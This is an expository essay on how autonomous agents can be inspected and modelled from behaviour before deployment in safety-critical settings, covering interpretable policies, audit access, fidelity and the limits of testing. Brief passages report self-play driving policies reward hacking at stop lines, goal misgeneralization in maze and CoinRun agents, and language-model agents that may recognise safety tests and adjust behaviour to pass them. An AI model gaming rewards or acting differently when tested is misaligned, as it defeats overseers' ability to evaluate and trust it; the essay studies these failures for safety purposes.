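# Inspecting autonomous agents before they are deployed in safety-critical settings, and modelling them from behaviour alone

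## Agents, policies and what an outside observer can see

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions that change them, without a person approving each choice. Examples include self-driving cars, warehouse robots, aircraft autopilots and programs that write, run and repair software. Engineers once wrote the decision rules of such systems by hand. Today they often use a learning algorithm instead, which produces a large array of numbers that may steer a car very well but that nobody can read as a rule.

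In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) begin from the view that people need to understand how an agent decides before they put it where a mistake can kill. As agents enter safety-critical domains, they write, it becomes important to understand the agents' internal mechanisms and representations, and people "with a range of backgrounds and remits" need sound mental models of how the agents learn and reason. They assert this more than they argue for it, and spend most of their short paper on a method for copying an agent's policy into a decision tree. The method never looks inside the agent, which fits a little oddly with the claim. The claim is also less obvious than it sounds, because passengers already trust their lives to pilots whose brains nobody has inspected, on the strength of examinations and flying hours.

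### A vehicle with five actions

The traffic simulator that Bewley and colleagues used is simple enough to illustrate most of the terms used here. Several vehicles drive around a track with junctions. At each time step, a vehicle receives its own speed, the distance to the next junction, and the distances and speeds of other vehicles heading for that junction. It then picks one of five acceleration levels, which determines its speed for the next step. A collision counts as a failure, and so does a stall in which traffic stops.

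The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the position and speed of every vehicle on the track. An *action* is one of the options open to the agent, here an acceleration level. The *policy*, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Part of a policy might be "brake hard if the junction is close and another vehicle will get there first". A deterministic policy gives the same action whenever the same state occurs. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on learning agents, uses a more general definition, in which a policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, π(a|s). A vehicle with such a policy might brake hard nine times in ten and gently the tenth time, in identical traffic, so an observer who saw it brake gently once would learn little about its policy.

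A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the usual mathematical description of the agent's task. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function p(s′|s, a) that gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives after each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history. For the vehicle, the state must therefore include speeds as well as positions, because positions alone don't show how fast each driver is moving. Positions and speeds are enough if the other drivers' behaviour depends on nothing else.

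Everything outside the agent is its environment, and where to draw that line is partly a matter of choice. In Sutton and Barto's driving exercise, the actions could be movements of the accelerator and steering wheel, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. In the simulator, the action is an acceleration level, so the engine and brakes belong to the environment. This matters in a crash investigation, because a brake failure is then not caused by the policy, and even a perfect account of the policy would not explain the crash.

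Agents rarely use the whole state. One policy in the simulator depends on just six features, including the vehicle's speed and its distance to the next junction. The features an agent's choice depends on are its *state representation*. The agent reduces the state s to a representation φ(s) and uses that to choose its action, so a = π(φ(s)). An observer who can see every vehicle on the track still does not know which six features the policy uses.

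Real vehicles add a further difficulty because their sensors do not capture the whole state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the general case, a *partially observable* MDP, in which the agent keeps an internal state that summarises what it has seen and done, updates it with each new observation, and uses it to choose actions. Suppose a pedestrian steps behind a parked van. A car that saw her two seconds ago may slow down, while a car that has just turned into the street may not, even though their cameras now deliver the same picture. To an outsider who has only that picture, the cars seem to follow different rules, though they differ only in what they remember.

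### Why a learned policy has no readable rule

*Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods in which an algorithm adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. The quantity it tries to increase is the expected *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The designer writes the reward. The chapter by Sutton and Barto is firm that a reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program should earn its reward for winning and not for taking pieces, or it may learn to take pieces and lose.

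*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) is a study of simulated driving in which the designers specified little about how to drive. Apart from a small amount of human driving data, the listed rewards are +1 for reaching a goal, −1 for a collision and −1 for leaving the road. The discount γ is 0.99 and a step lasts a tenth of a second, so a goal ten seconds away is worth about 0.37 of a goal reached at once. No listed reward is specifically for respecting right of way or leaving enough room behind a lorry. The policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, or *weights*. As the network drives, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that choices which led to more reward become more likely. This continues for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. Nobody writes down a driving rule at any point, and the algorithm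 has no reason to produce one. The network's memory layer has 256 units, and a standard layer of that size contains over half a million weights, most of which have some influence on most decisions. Reading them all would not help a person predict when the car will brake.

Compare the six-feature policy in the simulator of Bewley and colleagues. Its authors wrote it by hand as a branching set of conditions with 39 possible endpoints, and a patient reader could follow any decision from top to bottom. (Neither of the two policies they studied was a learned one, which is worth remembering when judging their results.)

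The search can also find policies that behave in ways its designers did not expect. *Self-play* is training in which copies of a policy learn by driving among one another. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports on policies trained this way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers eventually hope to deploy them. In scenarios the researchers had built, the policies almost always turned from the correct lane and crossed intersections without collisions. They also disregarded stop signs, relied too heavily on other vehicles to give way, and engaged in *reward hacking* (collecting reward in a way the designers had not intended) at traffic-light stop lines. The researchers found these habits by analysing how the policies drove, since they had no rule in which to look them up.

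### Which settings are safety-critical

Engineers usually call a system *safety-critical* if its failure could kill people, lose a great deal of money, or cause widespread environmental harm (Knight, *Safety Critical Systems*, 2002). The definition depends on the consequences of failure, not its likelihood, so a reliable pacemaker is as safety-critical as an unreliable one. Under NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022), software is safety-critical if it contributes to a hazard, controls or mitigates one, runs a safety-critical function, limits the damage after a hazardous event, or detects a dangerous state and corrects it. By the last criterion, an agent that only monitors a machine and intervenes when something goes wrong is also safety-critical. According to IEEE's reference entry *Safety Critical*, the obligations on developers of such systems include producing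 evidence of reliability before deployment.

Loss of money or equipment counts under most of these definitions, but the case for inspecting agents rests mainly on death and injury. Road vehicles are the clearest example. Aircraft have long used computers to relay the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Knight describes the Boeing 777's primary flight control system, which has three separate channels, each with three lanes that use different processors and compilers. Safety-critical medical devices include pacemakers, insulin pumps and surgical robots.

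Industrial control covers plants and machinery. Sutton and Barto give the example of a learning agent that sets the temperature and stirring rate of a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria that produces useful chemicals. The category also includes more dangerous applications, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Knight reports that when engineers tested such a system for the Sizewell B power station in Britain, it passed only 48% of the test cases. For many of the others, nobody could determine whether it had passed, which shows that observing what a system did is of limited use to someone who cannot work out what it should have done.

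The newest agents are software agents with access to real systems. Most are built around a large language model, a neural network that learned from text and produces text. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that search an entire codebase, plan a change in several steps, edit many files and run the result on the user's own machine. The terms used for the vehicle also apply here. The files and the conversation so far are part of the state, and each command is an action. Most of this work endangers nobody, but the danger depends on which systems the commands reach, and software can cause deaths without moving any machinery. On October 26, 1992, London's ambulance service switched from manual dispatch to a computer system, which essentially stopped working as demand rose through the day. Knight thinks there is good reason to believe that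 people died or were injured as a result. Zhu and colleagues also mention a search-and-rescue drone, so far only in simulation, whose flight is planned with the help of language models, so the distinction between software agents and physical ones is already becoming less clear.

### Watching, querying and reading the internals

How much an outsider can learn about an agent depends first on access. The weakest kind is *passive observation*, which means recording what the agent does in situations the observer did not choose. Bewley and colleagues take this role, which they call the "passive spectator". Their evidence is a list of pairs, (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, each giving the state of the track and the action the vehicle took. Their spectator still has more information than a bystander filming a real road, because the spectator sees the complete state at every step.

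*Active querying* means choosing the situations, tasks or questions to put to the agent. Suppose that in every recorded lap the vehicle braked as it approached a junction, and each time another vehicle was also approaching. The record is equally consistent with a policy of braking for junctions and a policy of braking for other vehicles. More laps of the same kind would not distinguish the two, but an observer who can place the vehicle at an empty junction can do so in one step.

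An outsider with access to the agent's internals can use *white-box methods*, which examine its code, weights or activations (the intermediate values a network computes on the way to its output). For the vehicle, an analyst could calculate how strongly a small change in each measured distance pushes it towards braking, without waiting for that distance to change in traffic. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds that an auditor with this access can retrain the system a little to look for abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out.

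Work on auditing classifies access somewhat differently. Casper and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to design inputs and study the outputs, and their scheme has no category for watching a system without querying it. Between black-box and full access they place a range of "grey-box" arrangements, in which the auditor sees some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. A separate category, "outside-the-box", covers documents, source code, training data and the findings of the developer's own tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead counts source code as part of white-box access, so it is worth checking what an audit report means by that term.

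A *black box* is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose workings the observer cannot read. The owner may keep the workings secret, or they may be open to view but unintelligible to anyone, as with the half-million weights. Handing over the file solves only the first problem. A system can also be a black box to one person and not to another. The people who wrote the traffic simulator's policies by hand could read them, but withheld them from the learning procedure.

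*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends query access as the minimum that any audit should have. Queries are easy to repeat, they require no knowledge of how the system works, and the answers are evidence about the system itself rather than its paperwork. Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that query access alone is not enough, because there are far too many possible inputs to try and auditors must guess which ones matter. These positions are compatible, and both seem right. For the vehicle, even six features with only twenty distinguishable values each would give 64 million situations.

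Access is best documented for outside auditors. Casper and colleagues found that, as far as was publicly known in January 2024, voluntary external audits of the leading proprietary systems had relied on querying the systems and on limited documentation. Regulators have whatever access the law gives them, and Casper and colleagues note that calls for audits often don't specify the form of access. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code.

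Other outsiders usually have less to work with. A hospital or haulage firm that buys an agent can test it as often as it likes, but the purchase seldom includes the weights or anyone able to interpret them. Users of a closed language model send it text and get text or actions back. An accident investigator may begin with only the log of a single drive, in a situation that nobody chose, and can rerun the same software in that situation only if the manufacturer supplies a copy.

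## What counts as an inspectable internal model

An *inspectable model* of an agent describes how the agent chooses its actions, in a form that a person can read, follow step by step and use to predict those actions accurately. The model need not be extracted from inside the agent. If someone fits a short list of rules to recorded driving and the rules predict the driving well, the list qualifies, even though the network that does the driving contains no such list. "Internal" refers to what the model describes, which is how the agent gets from a situation to an action.

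### Policy, features, goal and knowledge

The most direct thing to inspect is the agent's policy. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write game-playing programs in Python. The best program for Pong estimates where the ball will be five ticks ahead. It steers the paddle towards that height and holds still when the paddle is within four pixels of it, so anyone who reads the code can predict the next move.

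A model may instead describe the agent's state representation. Even a list of the features the agent uses is enough to answer some safety questions. If none of the features a vehicle uses change when a pedestrian steps into the road, the vehicle will not brake for her.

The agent's goal is what its choices are aimed at, such as arriving soon without a collision. If the agent is good at pursuing its goal, knowing that goal helps predict its behaviour in situations nobody has recorded. An agent may also have knowledge of what its actions do, which can be wrong even when the goal is right. A car whose planner assumes dry-road braking distances will brake too late on ice and slide into the junction. The Pong program lacks this kind of knowledge because it forecasts the ball's movement but doesn't represent what moving the paddle will achieve.

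Bewley and Lawry (2020) show in *TRIPLETREE* why a model of the policy alone may not be enough. Their method fits a decision tree to an agent's recorded states, actions and rewards. Each endpoint of the tree, or *leaf*, predicts the action the agent will take, the reward it will go on to collect, and how the state will change. They argue that a reader given only the action cannot answer many reasonable questions about how well the agent is doing or where it will go next. However, the predictions about reward and state change describe what happened in the recordings, and the agent's own goal and beliefs may be different.

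### The whole agent or one decision

*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) uses *global* interpretability to mean understanding how a trained model makes its predictions in general. *Local* interpretability concerns a single prediction. A local explanation of a driving decision might be that the vehicle would have braked if the other car had been five metres closer.

That sentence could be exactly what a crash investigator needs. It is much less useful to someone deciding whether to allow the vehicle on the road, because it covers one moment at one junction and she does not know which decisions will matter. A readable model of the whole agent explains every decision, but even a thousand explanations of single decisions may not explain the next one.

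### Tests of inspectability

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers call models interpretable without defining the word, and set out some more exact meanings. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the output in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can put in plain words. The third notion, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the training procedure, for example whether anyone can prove that it settles on a unique solution. This does not help a person predict what a particular agent will do. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these three criteria.

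Lipton noted that "small enough to run by hand" can refer to the size of the whole model or to the length of one calculation. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, used both to compare how readable different kinds of policy are. They rewrote each policy as plain Python, one operation after another, then timed a single decision and counted the bytes in the program. Decision trees took less time per decision than neural networks, but a network's program could be smaller than that of a tree with a similar number of parameters. Neither measurement shows how well a person understands a policy, which has to be tested in experiments with people.

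In a balanced decision tree with 10,000 leaves, at most 14 yes-or-no questions lead from the top to any leaf, so a person can work out any one decision in a minute or two. Reading all the leaves at a minute each would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks, and few readers would remember the first leaves by the time they reached the last. A computer can search the leaves for a dangerous combination, such as accelerating with a vehicle five metres ahead, but somebody has to think of the combination first. Such a tree therefore seems inspectable one decision at a time but not as a whole. The number of leaves is only a rough guide, however. Ringer and Tokic (2026) use it as their measure in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, but concede that a larger tree with clearly understandable conditions may be easier to read than a smaller one.

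A short formula can fail for a different reason. Kohler and colleagues print a complete policy for a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The policy computes three scores from two inputs, x and v, and takes the action with the highest score:

$\text{push left: } 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575$

$\text{coast: } -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63$

$\text{push right: } -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054$

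A reader can work out this policy's actions with a calculator. At x = −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, v = 0.02 gives scores of −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right. With v = −0.02 the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. Since x is position and v is velocity, the rule near the bottom is roughly to push in the direction the car is already moving, which is also how one gets a swing going. If x and v were instead the outputs of two unlabelled units in a neural network, the arithmetic would be the same, but nobody could say what the policy was doing or notice when it was wrong. Lipton's decomposability test excludes such anonymous features. He also warns that labelled features can mislead. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

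The last hard case is an accurate list of what an agent can do. A delivery robot's list might include opening doors, lifting 20 kilograms, and climbing stairs if its battery is more than half full. The list is short and every line has a meaning, but it doesn't predict which available action the robot will choose, so it is not a model of how the robot decides. It can still be used to rule out some actions, such as climbing stairs when the battery is half full or less.

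An observer can combine such a list with the agent's goal to deduce the rest only if the observer also knows how the agent plans. On six of ten simulated-robot tasks, a published planner that used the true physics simulator scored lower than Ahmed and colleagues' controllers, which do no planning. An observer who knew the planner's goal, knew that it had perfect knowledge of physics, and assumed it would plan well would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

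### Fidelity and performance

A readable model also has to be right about the agent. *Fidelity* is the usual measure. Write π_B for the black-box policy and π_W for the readable one, and choose a set of n situations. Then

$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of situations in which } \pi_W(s) = \pi_B(s)}{n}$

*Performance* is how well π_W does at the task when it is in control, usually measured by its expected return. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, argues that researchers keep confusing performance with fidelity. If the black box makes a mistake, a model gains fidelity by copying it but gains performance by correcting it. The correction is harmful for an inspector because it hides the flaw she is looking for.

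Bewley cites his own earlier study of the traffic simulator, in which the largest decision trees agreed with the original policy on more than 99.9% of unseen cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. In another study, trees that imitated a Mario-playing agent levelled off at about 30% less reward than the agent, and doubling their size by going from depth 6 to depth 7 brought no improvement. When decisions come quickly, even a model with high agreement can differ from the agent often. If the agent acts ten times a second and the model differs on one decision per thousand, they differ every 100 seconds on average. Each difference can also lead the model into situations that the agent never meets, where the agreement figure no longer applies.

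Fidelity therefore depends on which situations one counts. These may be the situations the black box visits, those the copy visits when it is in control, or those that matter for a particular question, such as near-collisions. Bewley criticises one group for fitting a tree on the states that the tree itself visits and then using it to prove properties of the original network, which may visit different states.

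He advises choosing one purpose for the model. If it is meant to replace the black box, it should maximise performance, regardless of fidelity. A model meant to help people understand a black box that stays in use should maximise fidelity and be treated as a "scientific instrument", which nobody would use to perform the task. This is mostly right but perhaps a little strict, because if a copy crashes where the original does not, that is useful evidence that the copy is unfaithful in ways that matter.

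### Rudin's case for building systems readable

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should replace the black box wherever a decision can seriously harm someone. Her main examples are courts, hospitals and lenders.

Rudin starts from the claim that making a model readable usually doesn't make it less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful features. COMPAS is a proprietary score, used in American courts, that draws on more than 130 factors to predict whether a person will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, three simple rules were about as accurate. They predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid,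 the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but it improved significantly when people could read the results and correct the data.

She also offers a reason to expect this elsewhere. A finite dataset usually leaves many different models almost equally accurate, and if there are enough of them, some are probably simple. To find one, an algorithm can search a family of models f for the lowest value of

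$\text{error}(f) + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$

where λ = 0.01 means accepting one extra percentage point of error to make the model one rule shorter.

An explanation attached to a black box cannot be entirely faithful. If it were, it would be a readable model with the same outputs, and the black box would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader may not know which. Even close agreement on outputs does not show that the reasons are the same. ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model could match the scores by using race even if COMPAS never did.

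Explanations can also be accurate but give almost no information. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that influenced a network. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same for one photograph of a dog. Adding an explanation to a black box also means that engineers have two models to debug.

She grants that readable models take more expertise and computation to build, but considers this a smaller burden than a flawed model in high-stakes settings. She suggests banning the deployment of black boxes for certain decisions when an equally good readable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well readable methods perform on the same task.

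The argument about faithfulness seems sound, although a model that is wrong 10% of the time is still useful if one knows where it is wrong. Her case depends mostly on the claim about accuracy, and her evidence for it comes largely from sorting people or equipment into risk groups, one case at a time. An agent, by contrast, acts repeatedly and changes the situations it meets. Her reasoning from limited data also applies poorly to an agent that has practised for billions of steps in a simulator. Bewley's point that very different policies can earn the same return offers a rough parallel, but one would have to check for each task whether any of those policies is readable.

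### Whether readable agents perform as well

For at least one family of tasks, a decision tree of limited depth has been proved optimal. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) showed in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* that for a maze with k obstacles in d dimensions, some decision tree of depth O(log k + 2^d) is an optimal policy. In a two-dimensional maze, doubling the number of obstacles adds only a constant number of questions. But each question is a linear formula, and Kohler and colleagues object that nobody has checked whether people can read such trees.

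In their own experiments, which covered more varied tasks, they fitted about 40,000 small policies (formulas, trees and small networks) to imitate trained neural networks. The small policies almost always matched the networks on simple control problems but fell short on average on simulated robots and Atari games. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, but none solved Seaquest, whose state contains 180 numbers. Ahmed and colleagues did better on Atari by writing programs from scratch instead of imitating a network. Their programs beat a standard neural method with 20 million steps of practice on three of six games and lost on the other three. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) also reports evolved programs competitive with neural policies.

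*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) keeps the perception of UniAD, a neural driving system, and replaces only its planner, testing sixteen textbook methods. The best of them searches for a path the car can physically follow around the obstacles, then chooses steering and acceleration for the next three seconds by minimising a penalty for discomfort, wrong speed and closeness to other vehicles. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) compares planners on nuPlan, a benchmark of simulated traffic based on recorded drives. The leading rule-based planner there, PDM-Closed, simulates five speeds at each of three positions in the lane and picks the combination with the best score.

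| Task | Readable policy | Neural policy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 233 | 149 | Ringer and Tokic |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 5,023 | 8,898 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Walker2d (walking robot) | 1,815 | 3,917 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Driving, UniAD's perception | 41.8 (best of sixteen) | 32.0 | Look |
| Driving, nuPlan with reactive traffic | 92.12 | 93.8 (best learned) | Le Large and colleagues |

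Ringer and Tokic's readable policies are trees with up to 1,024 leaves, so "readable" overstates how easy they are to read. The threshold for counting a task as solved also matters. Kohler and colleagues set it at 3,000 for HalfCheetah, which the tree easily passes despite scoring 44% less than the network it imitates.

The driving results also need careful interpretation. Seven of Look's sixteen planners did worse than UniAD's, and even the best was no improvement against cars that steered at the vehicle. A newer learned system scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. But in 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so the learned planner was at fault in those runs. *RAD-LAD* (2026) also reports that many learned planners struggle to match PDM-Closed for reliability. The benchmark may account for part of PDM-Closed's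 lead, because the other cars in nuPlan follow the same simple car-following rule that PDM-Closed extends. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) substituted more realistic traffic, rule-based planners scored lower.

In nearly all these experiments, the readable part starts after perception. The Atari programs receive a list of objects with positions and speeds, and Look's planners receive the cars that UniAD's network has detected. A rule such as "go round a stationary car" is only as inspectable as the network's judgement that there is a stationary car. Rudin says readability is harder to define for images. She points to networks that are roughly as accurate as ordinary ones and classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical heads and feathers from the training images, but interpreting a busy street is much harder than classifying a bird.

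On this evidence, Rudin's claim holds for simple control, and readable policies are at least competitive for planning a route among objects that another system has identified. The claim fails, so far, for agile robots. Some of that gap may be due to poor search rather than to readability itself. According to *SPOT* (2025), finding an optimal decision-tree policy is generally NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

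### Agents already built, and closed ones

Advice to build agents differently does not help with the ones already in use. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates policies built to be readable from *surrogate models*, which are readable stand-ins for an opaque policy. Rudin warns against surrogates, but an inspector given a finished network may have no alternative except to reject it. Nobody has a readable replacement of comparable ability for agents built around large language models. Zhu and colleagues want such agents to be designed for transparency from the start. Designers can make the permissions and the order of steps transparent, but the language model itself stays opaque.

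A compromise is to put readable checks around an opaque planner. Le Large and colleagues take one proposed path from PDM-Closed and one from a largely learned planner, reject any that would cause a collision within two seconds, score the rest by a published formula, and brake hard if none survives. The checks do not catch everything, but at-fault collisions over 1,118 scenarios fell from 25 with either planner alone to 16 with the combined system. An inspector can see why the system chose one path over another, but not why the learned planner proposed its path.

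The owner of a closed system may have a readable model and keep it secret. Rudin thinks COMPAS is such a case, because its documentation suggests that it would be readable if the company published it. Secrecy can also make models worse, because simple models are easy to copy and sellers therefore have a reason to complicate them. Her weaker rule would help, because a company can report how well readable alternatives perform without disclosing its own system.

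Without such a rule, an outsider has to build a model from the system's behaviour. *AgentXRay* (2026) attempts this for closed software agents. Given a set of tasks and the agent's final outputs, the method searches for a readable sequence of steps and tool calls that produces matching outputs. It considers only steps that run one after another, because searching every possible arrangement would take too long. Matching outputs don't show that the hidden agent took those steps, since different procedures can produce the same result.

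## Why good test results may not be enough

Building a readable model of an agent from its behaviour is a lot of work, and whoever pays for it may well ask why thorough testing isn't enough. The argument for the extra work has five premises:

1. Once deployed, the agent will meet situations that its tests did not cover.
2. Two decision rules that choose the same action in every test can choose different actions in those situations.
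3. A readable, faithful model of the agent lets people foresee the difference.
4. People can obtain such a model.
5. They can use it well enough to spot a dangerous rule.

The conclusion is that somebody should obtain such a model and check it before the agent goes anywhere it could kill or injure people.

This conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the premises alone. Inspection must also be worth the money and effort it takes and the delay in deploying a useful agent, and there must be no cheaper or easier method that works as well. Whether premises 4 and 5 hold depends on the particular methods used and on the people who read the results. Premises 1 to 3 are more general, and some arithmetic and a few documented cases largely settle them.

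### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each hour of operation, the same every hour and independently of what happened before. The probability that it gets through n hours without failing is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean run of n hours, testers still don't know p, but they can rule out values so high that a clean run would have been a fluke. If a fluke means anything less than 5% likely, the highest value they cannot rule out satisfies

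$(1-p)^n = 0.05$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When p is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$

If an agent runs for a thousand hours without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about three per thousand hours. The test cannot rule out any lower rate.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, the death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet must drive at least 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

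The test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, so it would pass only one time in twenty. A fleet ten times safer would pass about three times in four. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than showing that it is below some limit, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. By the same formula, about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

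Aircraft controls have to meet far stricter targets. Butler and Finelli write in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that life-critical systems usually require a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the bound gives n = 3 billion hours. That is about 342,000 years for one copy, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion about testing in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993).

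Engineers can track how a program's failure rate falls as they fix bugs and extrapolate to estimate when it will be safe enough, but finding the remaining bugs may take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and waiting for the 23rd bug to appear would take about 340,000 years.

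Simulation helps more, because a simulator can run thousands of copies of a driving agent faster than real time. Three billion simulated hours may be feasible. But the bound assumes that the situations an agent meets in service come from the same distribution as those in its tests. If children run into the road less often in the simulator than in town, or always run at the same speed, a clean simulated record bounds only the failures in the simulator.

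So premise 1 seems close to certain for an agent that works in the open world, but it is not true of every agent. If a policy reads only six coarse measurements, a computer could test all 64 million situations that the policy can distinguish. The test would be exhaustive, provided that somebody knows the policy reads nothing else.

### Two cars that pass the same tests

An example is enough to establish premise 2. Cars A and B have identical brakes, which take one second to engage and then slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second, either car needs $v + v^2/10$ metres to stop. Car A brakes when an obstacle is within that distance. Car B follows a version of the two-second rule taught to learner drivers, and brakes when an obstacle is within $2v$ metres.

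Testers try both cars at 10 metres per second, about 22 miles per hour, with a stationary obstacle at every distance they can think of. At that speed both formulas give 20 metres, so the cars behave identically in every test. More tests at the same speed would not tell them apart.

| Speed (m/s) | Car A brakes at | Car B brakes at | What happens to car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 m | 10 m | Stops early |
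| 10 | 20 m | 20 m | Stops just in time |
| 15 | 37.5 m | 30 m | Hits the obstacle at 19 mph |
| 20 | 60 m | 40 m | Hits the obstacle at 32 mph |

Testing at lower speeds would not help much either. Below 10 metres per second, car B brakes sooner than it needs to, so a tester who counted only collisions would pass both cars, even though the owner will then use them on a faster road.

Any finite set of tests is consistent with many rules like this, so premise 2 holds as a matter of logic. But the premise would matter very little if learning algorithms nearly always produced the rule their designers intended.

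### Right for the wrong reason

A model can do well on tests and still be unsafe to use, as a well-known medical case from the 1990s shows. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. A neural network was among the most accurate. Another method, which produced readable rules, learned from the same records that asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) explains that patients with asthma went straight into hospital, often into intensive care, and the treatment was so good that fewer of them died. The pattern was real, and a test on further records from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. But a hospital that used it to send patients with asthma home would have taken away the treatment that had lowered their risk. The researchers decided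 against using the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern and they had no way to check.

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with agents that act rather than only make predictions. The agents walk up a T-shaped maze and turn left or right to collect a reward pill. Agent A trained only in mazes where the pill was on the left if the floor was sandy and on the right if it was grassy. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. In mazes like the ones agent A trained in, both agents reached the pill about 99% of the time.

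The researchers then moved the pill without regard to the floor. Agent B still found it 99.6% of the time, while agent A's success rate fell to about half, the rate expected by chance. When they changed the floor instead, agent A's direction followed the floor almost every time, because it had learned to go left on sand.

A similar failure occurred in CoinRun, a simple video game, without anyone matching floors to pills. The agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin, which in training was always at the far right of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin elsewhere. The agent dodged the obstacles as skilfully as before, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is more worrying than clumsiness because the agent remains competent while doing the wrong thing.

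The driving policies that learned by self-play on a map of Tartu relied too heavily on other vehicles to give way, and may have a similar flaw. Such a policy can look careful among copies of itself, but an encounter with a human driver who expects it to stop would probably show quite quickly that it isn't.

Some of the most capable language-model agents can also notice when someone is testing them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for reading neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may pass a safety evaluation only because it has learned to recognise tests and adjust its behaviour. Such an agent's choices depend partly on whether it detects a test, and ordinary tests hold that factor constant.

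More generally, Barez and colleagues also write that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute their answers in radically different ways, one robust and the other brittle. For safety, however, this difference matters only if models that agree on the tested inputs behave differently on others. Two cars that responded identically to every possible input would crash in the same places, however they worked internally.

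These cases show that learning algorithms readily pick up such rules when the training data allow it, and that high scores in familiar situations do not reveal that this has happened. They do not show how common the problem is, and researchers set some of them up on purpose.
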